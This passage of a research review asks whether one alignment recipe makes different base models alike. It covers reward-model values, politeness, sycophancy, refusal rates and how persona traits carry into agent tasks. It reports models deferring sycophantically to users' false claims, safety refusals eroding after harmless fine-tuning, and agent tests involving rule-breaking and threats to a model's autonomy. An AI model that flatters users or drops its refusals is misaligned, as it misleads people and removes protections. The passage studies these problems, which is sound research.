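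To test whether the pattern was general, the team wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then compared how the reward models ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion covers relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

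When the question was about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, which suggests that the scores depend on the question's meaning and not only on the word being scored. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

Even the Llama models, though, had more words about relationships (communion) than about individual goals (agency) among their ten highest-scoring words for the best thing. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

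A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When asked about the best thing, Llama models favored words about authority and fairness, and Gemma models favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference in care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction for both questions, so they may reflect which words the models tend to use more than what they treat as good.

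The ten models also differ in size and training. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in the underlying language models, comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. Llama again favored agency and Gemma favored communion, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. The pretrained versions hadn't been through Meta's or Google's assistant training, so this is the study's best evidence that the difference began in pretraining.

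The team also used the KL formula in reverse. Any language model can be treated as the result of training another one with some reward, and rearranging the formula gives that reward:

r(y) = τ log[π₂(y) / π₁(y)] + constant

In the two-word example, turning model A into model B would take a reward that favors "Love" by 1.79τ, since the natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79. For real models, the team weighted the result by how often the two models use each word, because otherwise the largest scores go to junk words that neither model would ever produce. They then calculated the reward that would turn the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B into the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, just above a formatting mark.

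"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The difference generally grew with model size. Because these models were instruction-tuned, the comparison can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the companies' later training.

### How much data it takes to change a reward model

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models, again starting from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same preference pairs and settings for both. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, and another used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset.

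In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, and the models then moved toward each other. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". The rankings stabilized about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

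The gap remaining at that plateau was smaller in runs with more preference pairs, and with about 100,000 pairs it had mostly disappeared. The source of the pairs made little difference. The plateau therefore probably reflects how much a model can learn from two passes through a limited dataset, rather than a limit on what preference data can change.

The 100,000 figure is hard to generalize because the amount of data needed depends on which base models are compared. A third reward model, built on Qwen 2.5 3B, favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma one did. Its gap with the Llama model didn't narrow during the Skywork training and may have widened slightly. With about 100,000 pairs, it still differed from both of the other models.

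The other result comes from public reward models that a different group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The Llama and Gemma versions still differed strikingly. The group's method keeps the language model's original output layer and trains the model to continue producing text, which may have preserved the starting model's preferences. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the method's effect from the starting model's, but the comparison shows that a large dataset doesn't guarantee convergence.

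In their own training runs, they trained only low-rank adapters on models with 2 or 3 billion parameters. Full training could change a reward model more. They also fixed the random seeds and didn't estimate how much the gap varies between runs. This omission matters most for small effects such as the slight widening in Qwen.

One-word answers are also a narrow test. They let researchers score every word in a model's vocabulary, so the results don't depend on which answers happen to come up. But a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" on an abstract question may have little to do with how a reward model scores a page of advice to someone choosing between a job and a relationship. The team's earlier study found similar patterns in longer answers, including ones of two and nine tokens, but these are still far shorter than a typical chat response.

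Christian and colleagues also studied only the reward models. They argue that the highest-scoring words will appear more often in any assistant trained against these models, which follows from the KL formula, but they didn't train one to check. If they are right, a base model's preferences could influence the assistant through both the starting probabilities and the reward. Suppose a reward model built on A favors "Love" by 0.5, and one built on B from the same data favors it by 1.5. With τ = 1, "Love" rises to 52 percent in A and 95 percent in B, and the odds differ by a factor of 16 instead of 6. Using a single reward model for both would keep the factor at 6.

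### Two models learning to be polite

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on two preference datasets. They trained each model on each dataset once with DPO and once with PPO, making eight combinations. They expected the datasets to have different effects because UltraFeedback rewards truthfulness and following instructions, while Anthropic's HH-RLHF puts more weight on harmlessness. For each combination, they ran one pass of SFT on the preferred responses and then one pass of preference training.

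The test used situations in which honesty and kindness conflict. In one, somebody has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the model chooses what the expert would say from four descriptions and their negations. In an earlier study, people who wanted to be both honest and kind often chose indirect phrases, such as "not amazing" for a one-star cake.

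To interpret the choices, the team used a mathematical model of polite speech from that study. It gives each phrase a total value:

total value = ω_inf × information + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × impression

The three ω weights describe how much the speaker cares about information, kindness and impression. Information is how well the phrase would let the listener work out the true rating. Kindness is how high a rating the listener would infer. Impression is how well the phrase makes the speaker appear to strike a particular balance between being informative and being kind. A separate number, φ, describes that balance, from 1 for a speaker who wants to seem concerned only with information to 0 for one who wants to seem concerned only with kindness.

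The team estimated these numbers from how often a model chose each phrase. They also asked each model which phrases were literally true of each rating, so that a different understanding of "not bad" wouldn't be mistaken for a difference in values. The estimates responded sensibly to instructions. In commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, φ fell sharply when the team told them to make the listener feel good and rose when told to be informative.

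The difference between Qwen and Llama persisted through training. With both datasets and both methods, Qwen put more weight on information and less on impression than Llama did. It generally put less weight on kindness too, though that difference was smaller. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training, and the two models didn't converge afterward.

The datasets also mattered, mostly as the team had expected. UltraFeedback led both models to put more weight on information than HH-RLHF did, and HH-RLHF led both to put more weight on kindness, especially under DPO. This roughly matches the KL formula, which predicts that the same preferences will move both models in the same direction and leave a gap between them. The match is only rough because the formula concerns the odds of individual responses, while the ω weights are estimates from a separate model of behavior.

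The training recipe's influence is clearest in φ, which ended up at about 0.7 under PPO for all four combinations of starting model and dataset. Under DPO, Qwen's φ rose almost to 1 with both datasets, while Llama's stayed more balanced. People told to be informative in the earlier study had a φ of 0.49, so even the PPO-trained models leaned further toward seeming informative than they did.

PPO may have had this effect because Murthy and colleagues used the same reward model, ArmoRM, for every starting model and dataset, and set the KL penalty's weight at only 0.001. The formula predicts convergence when the reward is shared and the penalty is weak. These conditions may also explain why PPO didn't hold the models as close to their starting points as it seemed to in *Value Drifts*. The weight for DPO was 0.1, but the two weights aren't directly comparable because the rewards may be on different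 scales.

The differences in the ω weights remained even under PPO. A single pass of training at a low learning rate may not have been enough to remove them. It's also possible that the reward model scored the two models' trade-offs about equally, in which case training would have done little to change either one.

ArmoRM also makes the PPO results less independent than they seem. Its developers trained it on parts of both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so the PPO runs meant to represent different datasets shared a reward model that had learned from both. That would make the choice of dataset look less important. ArmoRM is also built on Llama and is one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested, so the reward used to train Qwen may have reflected some of Llama's preferences. If so, a Qwen-based reward model might have left the two assistants less similar, but the experiment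 didn't include one.

Murthy and colleagues conclude that the choice of base model and pretraining data may matter more than the choice of preference dataset or training method. Their results support this claim for the starting model but don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because both starting models were already assistants. The shared SFT stage probably reduced the original differences, as they acknowledge, so the gap between the true base models could have been larger.

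The test also measures manner only in a limited way. A model that picks "not amazing" from a list might write something quite different if it could answer freely. The team tried early on to let smaller models produce their own phrases but ran into technical problems. The polite-speech model was designed for people, so its weights may not be the best description of what a language model is doing, even when they fit its choices well.

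## Refusals and sycophancy after the same training on different models

Many alignment recipes train models directly to refuse harmful requests, and some train them not to flatter, so these behaviors are a good test of whether one recipe can make different models alike. Training could move every model in the same direction, by the same amount or to the same end point, but one of these doesn't guarantee the others. If the rate of sycophantic answers falls from 30 to 5 percent in one model and from 10 to 5 percent in another, the direction and end point are the same but the size of the change differs.

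### One reward for five models

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, 2026) applied the same reinforcement learning setup to five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on 800 true-or-false questions, each paired with a user's claim that contradicted the correct answer.

Their reward is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from 2004 for getting honest answers to questions when the scorer doesn't know the correct ones. For each question, the model writes 64 responses. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how often others will answer "true". Its reward has two parts:

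reward = log(share giving this answer / share the group predicted) − KL divergence between the actual shares and this response's prediction

The first part is positive when an answer is more common than the geometric mean of the group's 64 predictions. The second part penalizes inaccurate predictions.

Suppose 75 percent of the responses answer "false" and 25 percent "true", and all of them predicted a split of 60 and 40 percent. The first part of the reward is log(0.75 / 0.60) = 0.22 for "false" and log(0.25 / 0.40) = −0.47 for "true". Every response also loses 0.05 for its prediction, so the rewards are 0.17 and −0.52. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely, so it favors "false" whether or not "false" is correct.

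The reward therefore depends on the starting model. If 75 percent of another model's responses sided with the user and the group had predicted 60 percent, the sycophantic answer would earn the 0.17. The same formula can push two models toward opposite answers, whereas SFT on a fixed dataset pushes both toward the same answer. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that sycophantic answers earn less than honest ones on average in very large groups, but this may not hold while the model's predictions are still inaccurate.

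The training used the same questions, reward and main settings for all five models, without a KL penalty. In one test, the models answered 100 new questions with and without a user's false claim. In another, a user pushed back over five turns, and the score was the average number of turns before the model first gave way. The table shows the results before and after training.

| Model | Answers that changed when the user made a claim | Changes toward the claim, per 100 questions | Accuracy with the claim present | Turns held, out of 5 |
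|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 23% → 4% | 20 → 3 | 80% → 93% | 2.78 → 3.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33% → 33% | 28 → 18 | 63% → 78% | 2.37 → 2.65 |
| Phi-3-mini | 22% → 13% | about 18 → 7 | 75% → 92% | 3.10 → 4.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10% → 12% | 9 → 8 | 90% → 91% | 3.52 → 3.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% → 19% | 10 → 10 | 84% → 86% | 3.19 → 3.81 |

The middle column is calculated from the published accuracies. The user's claim was always false, so the drop in accuracy when the claim was present equals the share of answers that changed toward it minus the share that changed away from it.

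The models moved in the same direction on some measures but not on others. All five held out longer and answered more accurately under pressure, although Qwen's and Gemma's accuracy gains were too small to mean much. The share of changed answers fell only in SmolLM3 and Phi-3, and only SmolLM3's drop was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Llama changed 33 percent of its answers both before and after training, but it deferred to the user less afterward. Before training, 28 of its 32 changed answers moved toward the user's false claim. After training, 18 of 33 did, and the other 15 went from wrong to right even though the user was arguing for the wrong answer.

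The size of the change differed widely between models. The log-odds of a change toward the claim, which allow for the models' different starting points, fell by about 2.1 in SmolLM3, 1.2 in Phi-3, 0.6 in Llama and 0.1 in Qwen, and didn't fall in Gemma. The models' rates of changed answers didn't converge either. They ranged from 10 to 33 percent before training and from 4 to 33 percent after it. SmolLM3 went from the second most deferential model to the least.

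The same training left two models far apart in one of the multi-turn settings, where the user argued against the position a model had taken in a debate. Phi-3 held out for 4.9 turns after training, up from 1.5, while Llama stayed at about one. But the debates had no correct answer, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

The researchers' rule was to choose the checkpoint with the fewest changed answers on a validation set. For Phi-3, this rule selected a checkpoint that gave the same answer to every question, so no user could sway it. The researchers instead used the correct answers to choose an earlier checkpoint by hand.

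The best amount of training also differed between models. SmolLM3 was still improving after 1.8 passes through the data, when 6 percent of its validation answers changed. Gemma did best after 0.4 passes, when 23 percent changed, and had worsened to 34 percent by 1.6 passes. This could be because the reward depends on each model's own answers, but Mytsyk and colleagues didn't test this.

Varying the reward on SmolLM3 gives a rough idea of how much the recipe matters. Four alternative versions, including one that simply rewarded correct answers, reduced changed answers by 14 to 21 points, close to the original's 19. A fifth, which dropped the prediction score, increased them by 24 points. Switching the starting model therefore altered the result more than four of the five changes to the reward did, but less than removing the prediction score.

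With one run per model and 100 test questions, differences of a few points could easily be chance. The contrast between SmolLM3 and Gemma is less likely to be chance, but it can't be attributed to pretraining because all five models had already been trained as assistants.

### Which kinds of sycophancy come from where

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three model families as base models and after every stage of training to find out when sycophancy first appears. The families were SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 (which the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model). The table shows each family's sycophancy score, in percent, as a base model, after SFT and at the end of training.

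| Kind of sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user objects | 65.9 → 53.4 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.7 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinions | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 93.5 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 74.0 |

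Between the base model and the end of training, all three model families became less likely to give up a correct answer and more likely to agree with an opinion, which shows that sycophancy isn't a single trait with a single origin. Because each family has its own base model and recipe, the comparison can't show what one recipe does to several bases.

In the self-image test, validation (telling users that their feelings or actions are fine) and indirectness (avoiding plain advice) rose sharply at SFT in every model family. Framing (accepting the assumptions in a user's question) was already common in the base models and mostly stayed about the same.

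If two finished assistants both accept users' assumptions, a shared recipe may not be the reason. Recipes are more likely to create a tendency to validate users. But Yang and colleagues point out that other companies' frontier models generated a sizable share of the supervised fine-tuning data, so the three families could have learned to validate users from similar teacher models, even though their recipes differ.

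On opinions, the model families started within 1 point of each other and ended within 2. Most of SmolLM3's increase came in midtraining, while about half of OLMo 3's came in the final reinforcement learning stage. Very different training can therefore produce similar final scores, at least on a test where scores are already close to the maximum.

Preference training, which researchers often blame for sycophancy, raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy were also SFT datasets, though this doesn't prove they caused it. The base models' scores are the least certain of these results, because these models often wrote malformed answers and needed a different prompt format for the self-image test.

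### The Tülu 3 recipe on two bases

The training recipes are more closely matched in the comparison of refusals. The Allen Institute developed its Tülu 3 recipe on Llama 3.1 and then applied it to its own OLMo 2 base models. The recipe consists of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* compares the models on the same safety tests. The final 7B OLMo 2 model scored 93.3, while Tülu 3 8B, which is built on Llama, scored 75.4. Meta's own assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 70.2. Tülu 3 8B therefore scored closer to Meta's assistant than to the OLMo model, even though the OLMo model was trained with nearly the same recipe. This is what we would expect if the base model matters most.

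But the recipes differed. OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than Llama. The team also changed the preference data, using responses from models with permissive licenses and from early versions of OLMo 2. The new data can't have created OLMo's high score, because the 7B model had already reached 94.6 after SFT and its score fell slightly afterward. The data could still explain part of the gap if Llama's score fell much more in the later stages.

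The score averages several benchmarks, which use a classifier called WildGuard to judge whether a model refused or complied (*Tulu 3*, 2024). This single average can't show whether OLMo also refuses more harmless requests.

Comparing Tülu 3 with an earlier case makes it less likely that recipes simply work better on the base they were developed for. When the Allen Institute applied its older TÜLU 2 data to the first OLMo model, *OLMo* (2024) reported that the result performed worse than the Llama 2 version. The team suggested that Llama 2 might have been trained on some of the test questions, or that the data suited Llama because they had designed it mainly for Llama models. With Tülu 3, however, the base that the recipe was developed on did worse on safety.

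The four sizes of OLMo 2 provide a second comparison, with more closely related bases. The table gives their safety scores after each stage.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |

After SFT, the models were within 1.4 points of each other despite a 32-fold range in size, but by the end of training they were 7.4 points apart. Lu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their six copies of a 1B model, which matched on refusals after SFT and diverged during DPO.

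The later stages weren't identical here, though. The 1B and 32B models used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the 7B and 13B models, and the 13B model had two extra rounds of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The SFT data also varied slightly, because the team removed examples that mentioned a date cutoff for the 1B and 32B models. Those examples seemed to make models begin answers with "As an AI language model".

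The preference data may explain why safety fell after SFT. A judging model rated responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, so the ratings did not directly reward refusing a harmful request. How much of its SFT behavior each model kept was then a side effect of the later stages.

OLMo 3, the next generation, followed a similar course. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the 7B base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0 percent of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. SFT cut this to 3.0 percent in the chat version and 8.9 percent in the reasoning version. DPO then raised the rate in both. The final models, at 3.9 and 7.6 percent, were much closer to each other than to their shared base. On this base at least, different SFT data therefore moved refusals in the same direction and to fairly similar levels.

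### How easily the refusals wear off

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's refusals survive further training. They fine-tuned each of seven chat models on each of five harmless datasets three times, for a total of 105 runs. Each run trained low-rank adapters on 1,600 examples.

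A run counted as weakening refusal if the model's compliance with harmful test requests rose by at least 10 percentage points after training. Alpaca, the general instruction set, weakened refusal in all 21 runs. GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, did so only in OLMo 2 13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points across the three runs. In the other six models, compliance changed by no more than a few points.

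The dataset's effect clearly depended on the model. A developer who had tested only the other six models would have concluded that mathematics problems were safe to train on, which was false for the seventh. All three OLMo runs showed the same effect, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Alpaca and two similar instruction datasets more consistently raised compliance with harmful requests, but the size of the increase varied by model. Across the three datasets, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rose from 0.7 percent to between 34 and 59 percent, while Qwen3 32B's rose from 2.1 percent to between 13 and 22 percent. Llama complied less often than Qwen before this training and more often after it, so a refusal test on a finished model can miss a large difference in how well refusals hold up under further training.

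Results also varied considerably between random seeds. For the same model and dataset, the highest and lowest of the three seeds typically differed by 5 points, but in one case by 26. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds crossed the 10-point threshold and others didn't. The 40 combinations include an eighth model, which has a mixture-of-experts design.

The starting models were all finished assistants, so the differences between them may not come from pretraining. Cao and colleagues also studied how refusals weaken, not how alignment training creates them. But many developers keep training a model after teaching it to refuse, and two models that have identical refusal rates after the same alignment training may differ after further training.

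### Which behavior transfers more evenly

On this evidence, refusals of harmful requests transfer somewhat more evenly across models than resistance to sycophancy. SFT on refusals moved every size of OLMo 2 to nearly the same score, while one anti-sycophancy reward left five models further apart in how often they changed their answers. This is plausibly because refusal is a fairly specific behavior that SFT data can demonstrate thousands of times. Sycophancy covers several behaviors, some of which base models already have, and training that reduces one can leave another unchanged.

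The comparison is unfair, though, because the OLMo 2 models came from one developer and had similar pretraining data, while the five models in the sycophancy experiment came from five developers. The closest equivalent for refusals is the gap between Llama and OLMo 2, which was 18 points.

The training methods also differed. The models learned to refuse mainly from fixed examples, while the reward for resisting sycophancy depended on each model's own answers. Sycophancy training might transfer just as evenly if researchers used the same method for it. Maiya and colleagues trained a sycophantic persona into Llama, Qwen and Gemma with mostly the same procedure, so training can target the trait directly.

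In a separate comparison, Mytsyk and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 on 1,600 fixed examples in which the assistant gave the correct answer whether or not the user had made a false claim. This reduced the share of changed answers from 24 to 1 percent, slightly better than their own method, and used about one eightieth of the compute. They tried it only on SmolLM3. A fairer test would repeat this fine-tuning on the other four models, with several seeds each, which would show whether the uneven results came from sycophancy itself or from the reward.

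## Whether characters that match in tests also match in use

Most of the evidence that one recipe makes different models alike comes from short chats, and most of the training uses short chats too. A match in chat is consistent with all three views, since training could hide a base model's lasting tendencies there, but the views have different implications elsewhere. If the recipe determines the character, two models that match in chat should still match when they run tools, write emails or talk to someone for hours. If the base model's tendencies persist, or if they fill in what training leaves open, the models' differences should reappear as situations become less like the training data.

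### How close a correlation of 0.87 is

In the open character training experiments, the trait rankings of Llama, Qwen and Gemma had an average correlation of 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Spearman's formula turns this into a number of rank places. For n traits with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a trait's places in the two rankings. Rearranging gives the average squared difference:

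mean of d² = (1 − ρ) × (n² − 1) / 6

With about 150 traits, (n² − 1) / 6 is about 3,750. At a rank correlation of 0.87, the mean squared difference between a trait's two ranks is 0.13 × 3,750, or about 487, and its square root is about 22 places.

| Rankings compared | Correlation | Root-mean-square difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated rankings | 0 | 61 places |
| The three models before training | 0.44 | 46 places |
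| The three models after training on the loving constitution | 0.87 | 22 places |

The exact list of 144 traits gives figures one or two places lower. Training therefore halved the typical difference, but a trait that ranks 40th in one trained model could easily rank 20th or 60th in another. Squaring gives large differences extra weight, so a few traits whose ranks differ widely between models could account for much of the 22.

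The calculation uses the average correlation for three pairs of models as if each pair had that correlation. Correlations of 0.95, 0.83 and 0.83 also average 0.87, and they correspond to differences of about 14, 25 and 25 places. In that case, two of the models would be close and the third noticeably different.

The ratings also spread out during training, so a gap of 22 places in rank may reflect a larger difference in how often a model chooses a trait than the same gap did before training.

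The test also differs from ordinary use. Maiya and colleagues used three versions, which asked the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the trait that felt most like its own, or a trait at random. A model that picks "gentle" when offered a choice of personalities may not behave gently in a conversation that doesn't mention personality.

### From chat to an agent's emails

In a 2026 replication, researchers ran the published Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as agents. They covered ten of the eleven personas, leaving out the misaligned one because they couldn't access it. Each model received a long set of instructions, a list of tools and a task. The researchers simulated the tools' replies until the model sent an email, then gave the email's text to the classifiers that identify personas from chat responses.

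In chat, the classifiers' F1 scores were 0.94 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. In the emails, they fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Guessing among 11 personas would score about 0.09, so the training still had some effect. For models trained only with DPO, the email scores were between 0.18 and 0.26, which suggests that the later training on self-written data helped the personas carry over to emails.

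The three models' scores were within 0.08 of each other in chat but up to 0.26 apart in emails. A developer who looked only at chat would have thought the recipe worked about equally well on all three. The comparison is rough because each model has its own classifier.

Most of the drop came from the agent setup, and a smaller part came from the email format. The researchers separated the two by removing the agent instructions and asking the models just to draft the email, since anyone may suppress their personality in a work email, especially when writing on someone else's behalf. The result also suggests that the drop wasn't mainly caused by classifiers trained on chat failing to recognize a persona in an email. If it were, the drafts should have scored about as badly as the emails the agents sent.

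The replication doesn't show what replaced the missing personas. The three models' emails could be more alike than their chats if all three fell back on the same neutral office style, but would be less alike if each returned to its earlier manner. The researchers didn't compare the models' emails with each other, so the result shows that the trained character weakened but not that the base models' differences came back. All three models are also small, and larger ones may carry a character over better.

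Changing the topic seems to matter less than changing the format, at least for sycophancy. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, models trained to be sycophantic about legal questions were roughly as sycophantic about medicine, finance, security and sport. But the tests only used requests for advice, with no tools or tasks.

Google DeepMind had more success moving traits from chat to agent tasks. Its interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic conversations in which the assistant showed good traits while giving difficult advice. Each conversation had a single turn, and none involved tools. The team then tested the model in four settings unlike the training data:

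- acting as a therapist to a client with worsening delusions
- pursuing a target with tools when breaking a rule would help
- handling company emails that revealed a threat to the model's own autonomy
- talking for five turns with another model that tried to make it break character

The model improved in all four, though only mildly in some. These tests measure good conduct, whereas the email experiment measured whether a voice was still recognizable. Good conduct may carry over better than a sarcastic or poetic manner. The Gemini team also used a much more capable model and mixed the new conversations into its ordinary SFT data. Because they tested only one base model, their result doesn't show whether another would have improved as much.

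Some of the loss in agent settings may be easy to prevent. Anthropic found that including tool definitions in Claude's training data improved results even when the training examples didn't use the tools.

Long conversations can also weaken a character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activations over many turns and found that they moved furthest from the usual assistant persona in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and only slightly during coding and writing. The pattern varied between models, so two assistants that match on short coding requests could differ after an hour of emotional conversation.

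### Changes to traits the recipe didn't target

Training one trait can change others, and two models could match on the trained trait while differing on the rest. *Side Effects of Character Training*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, measured changes in untrained traits in models trained on each of the eleven open character training constitutions.

The measurements came from EigenBench, a method that Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, designed for values on which reasonable judges may disagree. Two models answer the same dilemma, and a third chooses the answer that better fits a constitution. The models that answer don't see the constitution, and the judge doesn't know which models wrote the answers. After many such comparisons, a statistical model estimates T, a table of how much each model, acting as a judge, trusts every other model's answers. The final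 scores t satisfy

t = tT

which means that a model's score is the average trust it receives, with each judge weighted by its own score. Chang and colleagues found that the results agreed closely with human judgments.

The side-effects study converted the scores to an Elo scale, on which a gain of 400 points means ten times as much trust. Training on a constitution raised a model's score on that constitution by 156 points on average, which means about 2.5 times as much trust as the untrained model received. The gains ranged from 241 points for sycophancy to 15 for goodness, the constitution that Maiya and colleagues call flourishing.

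The most consistent side effect was also on goodness, which fell after training on any of the other ten constitutions, including the loving one. Surprisingly, sarcasm training raised the misalignment score by 140 points, more than the 115 points from training on the misalignment constitution itself.

A sarcastic model may not really be more dangerous than one trained to mislead people, though. All the test questions were dilemmas about AI risk, and a judge could take a sarcastic "yes" to an unethical plan at face value. When the researchers prompted for sarcasm instead of training it in, the judges treated the irony as a performance and sarcasm was no longer linked with misalignment. The researchers also acknowledge that EigenBench is less reliable for a constitution like misalignment, because it gives the most weight to judges that score well on the constitution, and a misaligned model may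 be a poor judge.

The character-trained models all started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, so the results can't show whether Llama or Gemma would have the same side effects. The study's explanation for the loss of goodness suggests that they might not. Qwen's original training had already made it helpful, honest and harmless, so further training could reduce its goodness much more than improve it. A starting model with less of this original training could gain goodness from the same character training. The main comparison also used models from the end of the DPO stage, before the training on self-written data.

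Another 2026 experiment suggests that some side effects come from the training procedure rather than the constitution. Researchers adapted the same training for Llama 3.1 8B, using a constitution that told the model not to vary on any of five broad personality traits. This training changed how often the model wrongly apologized when a user objected to a correct answer, by almost as much as training it to be agreeable did. The researchers also trained versions of Qwen and Gemma but ran this test only on Llama.

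In products, the developer's instructions also affect the character. The side-effects study combined three kinds of training (loving, sarcastic and misaligned) with three matching prompts. Leaving aside any interaction between the two, training accounted for 79 percent of the variation in scores and the prompt for 21 percent. But on the misalignment constitution, the prompt accounted for 57 percent. Two assistants that match without instructions may therefore stop matching once developers add some.

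### What each kind of test hides or exaggerates

Different tests of the same model can give different results. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) had models rate possible responses to a set of situations one at a time, choose between pairs of responses, and write their own responses to the same situations. It then ranked ten broad values, such as security and achievement, separately for each method. Across 17 model configurations, the median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and written responses, and 0.43 between ratings and written responses.

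At a correlation of 0.43, an item's position typically differs by about 3 places between two lists of ten, according to the formula used earlier, compared with about 4 for unrelated lists. Two different models' rankings can therefore be more alike on one test than a single model's rankings are across two tests, although a short list of values and a long list of traits aren't directly comparable.

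The main kinds of test err in different ways:

| Test | How it can hide differences | How it can exaggerate differences |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Models give the socially approved answer | Small changes in the method shift the answers |
| Forced choice | Rankings leave out how strongly a model shows each trait | A habit of picking one answer position looks like a difference in values |
| Model judge | The judge's own habits affect every model's score | The judge mistakes a difference in style for one in values |
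| One-word ranking | Models that choose the same word may act differently | A tiny change in probability can change the top word |
| Behavior in tasks | Equal average rates can cover different decisions | A weak model may behave well only because it can't do otherwise |

Self-report is probably the most likely kind of test to hide differences between models. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models a personality questionnaire and told them either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. When the models rated one statement at a time, telling them to make a good impression moved their scores far toward the socially desirable end. The shift was much smaller when they chose between two equally desirable statements.

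Models' self-reports also predict their behavior poorly. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found little or no link between a model's self-reported agreeableness and its sycophancy, or between its self-reported self-control and its risk-taking. Google DeepMind's team similarly found that early versions of Gemini trained on documents about the desired traits got better at listing those traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

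Surveys can also err in the other direction. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared models' answers to the World Values Survey with people's. How closely they matched depended on whether the models reasoned before answering and whether the test took one answer or sampled many.

Forced-choice tests make it harder for a model to give the approved answer, but they only score traits relative to each other. A model that shows all its traits weakly can therefore have the same trait ranking as one that shows them all strongly.

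The position of the answers causes a less obvious problem, which may also have distorted some results in *Alignment Pretraining*. If a model always picks option A, it appears to choose honesty and kindness equally often once researchers swap the order of the options. It therefore seems to differ by 50 points from a model that always chooses honesty over kindness. Two models that always pick option A would look identical for the same reason.

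Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this habit in current models and showed that it depends on how researchers access them. DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly gave the same letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas when accessed through one setup, but on only 22 percent of them through another that allowed reasoning. Its apparent decisiveness rose from 0.06 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1 (always choosing the same side). Disagreements in which two models clearly favored opposite sides were much less affected. The trait-choice test avoids the simplest form of this problem because the model writes a reply instead of a letter, though the order of the two traits could still influence the reply.

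Free answers need a scorer to interpret them. Chetvergov and colleagues had five automatic scorers assess the same answers. With one scorer as the reference, the other four picked the same top value in 31 to 82 percent of cases. Differences in style could also distort direct comparisons between models, so *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) measured changes within each model. EigenBench uses several judges to reduce the influence of any one judge's errors, but the judges could still share a bias.

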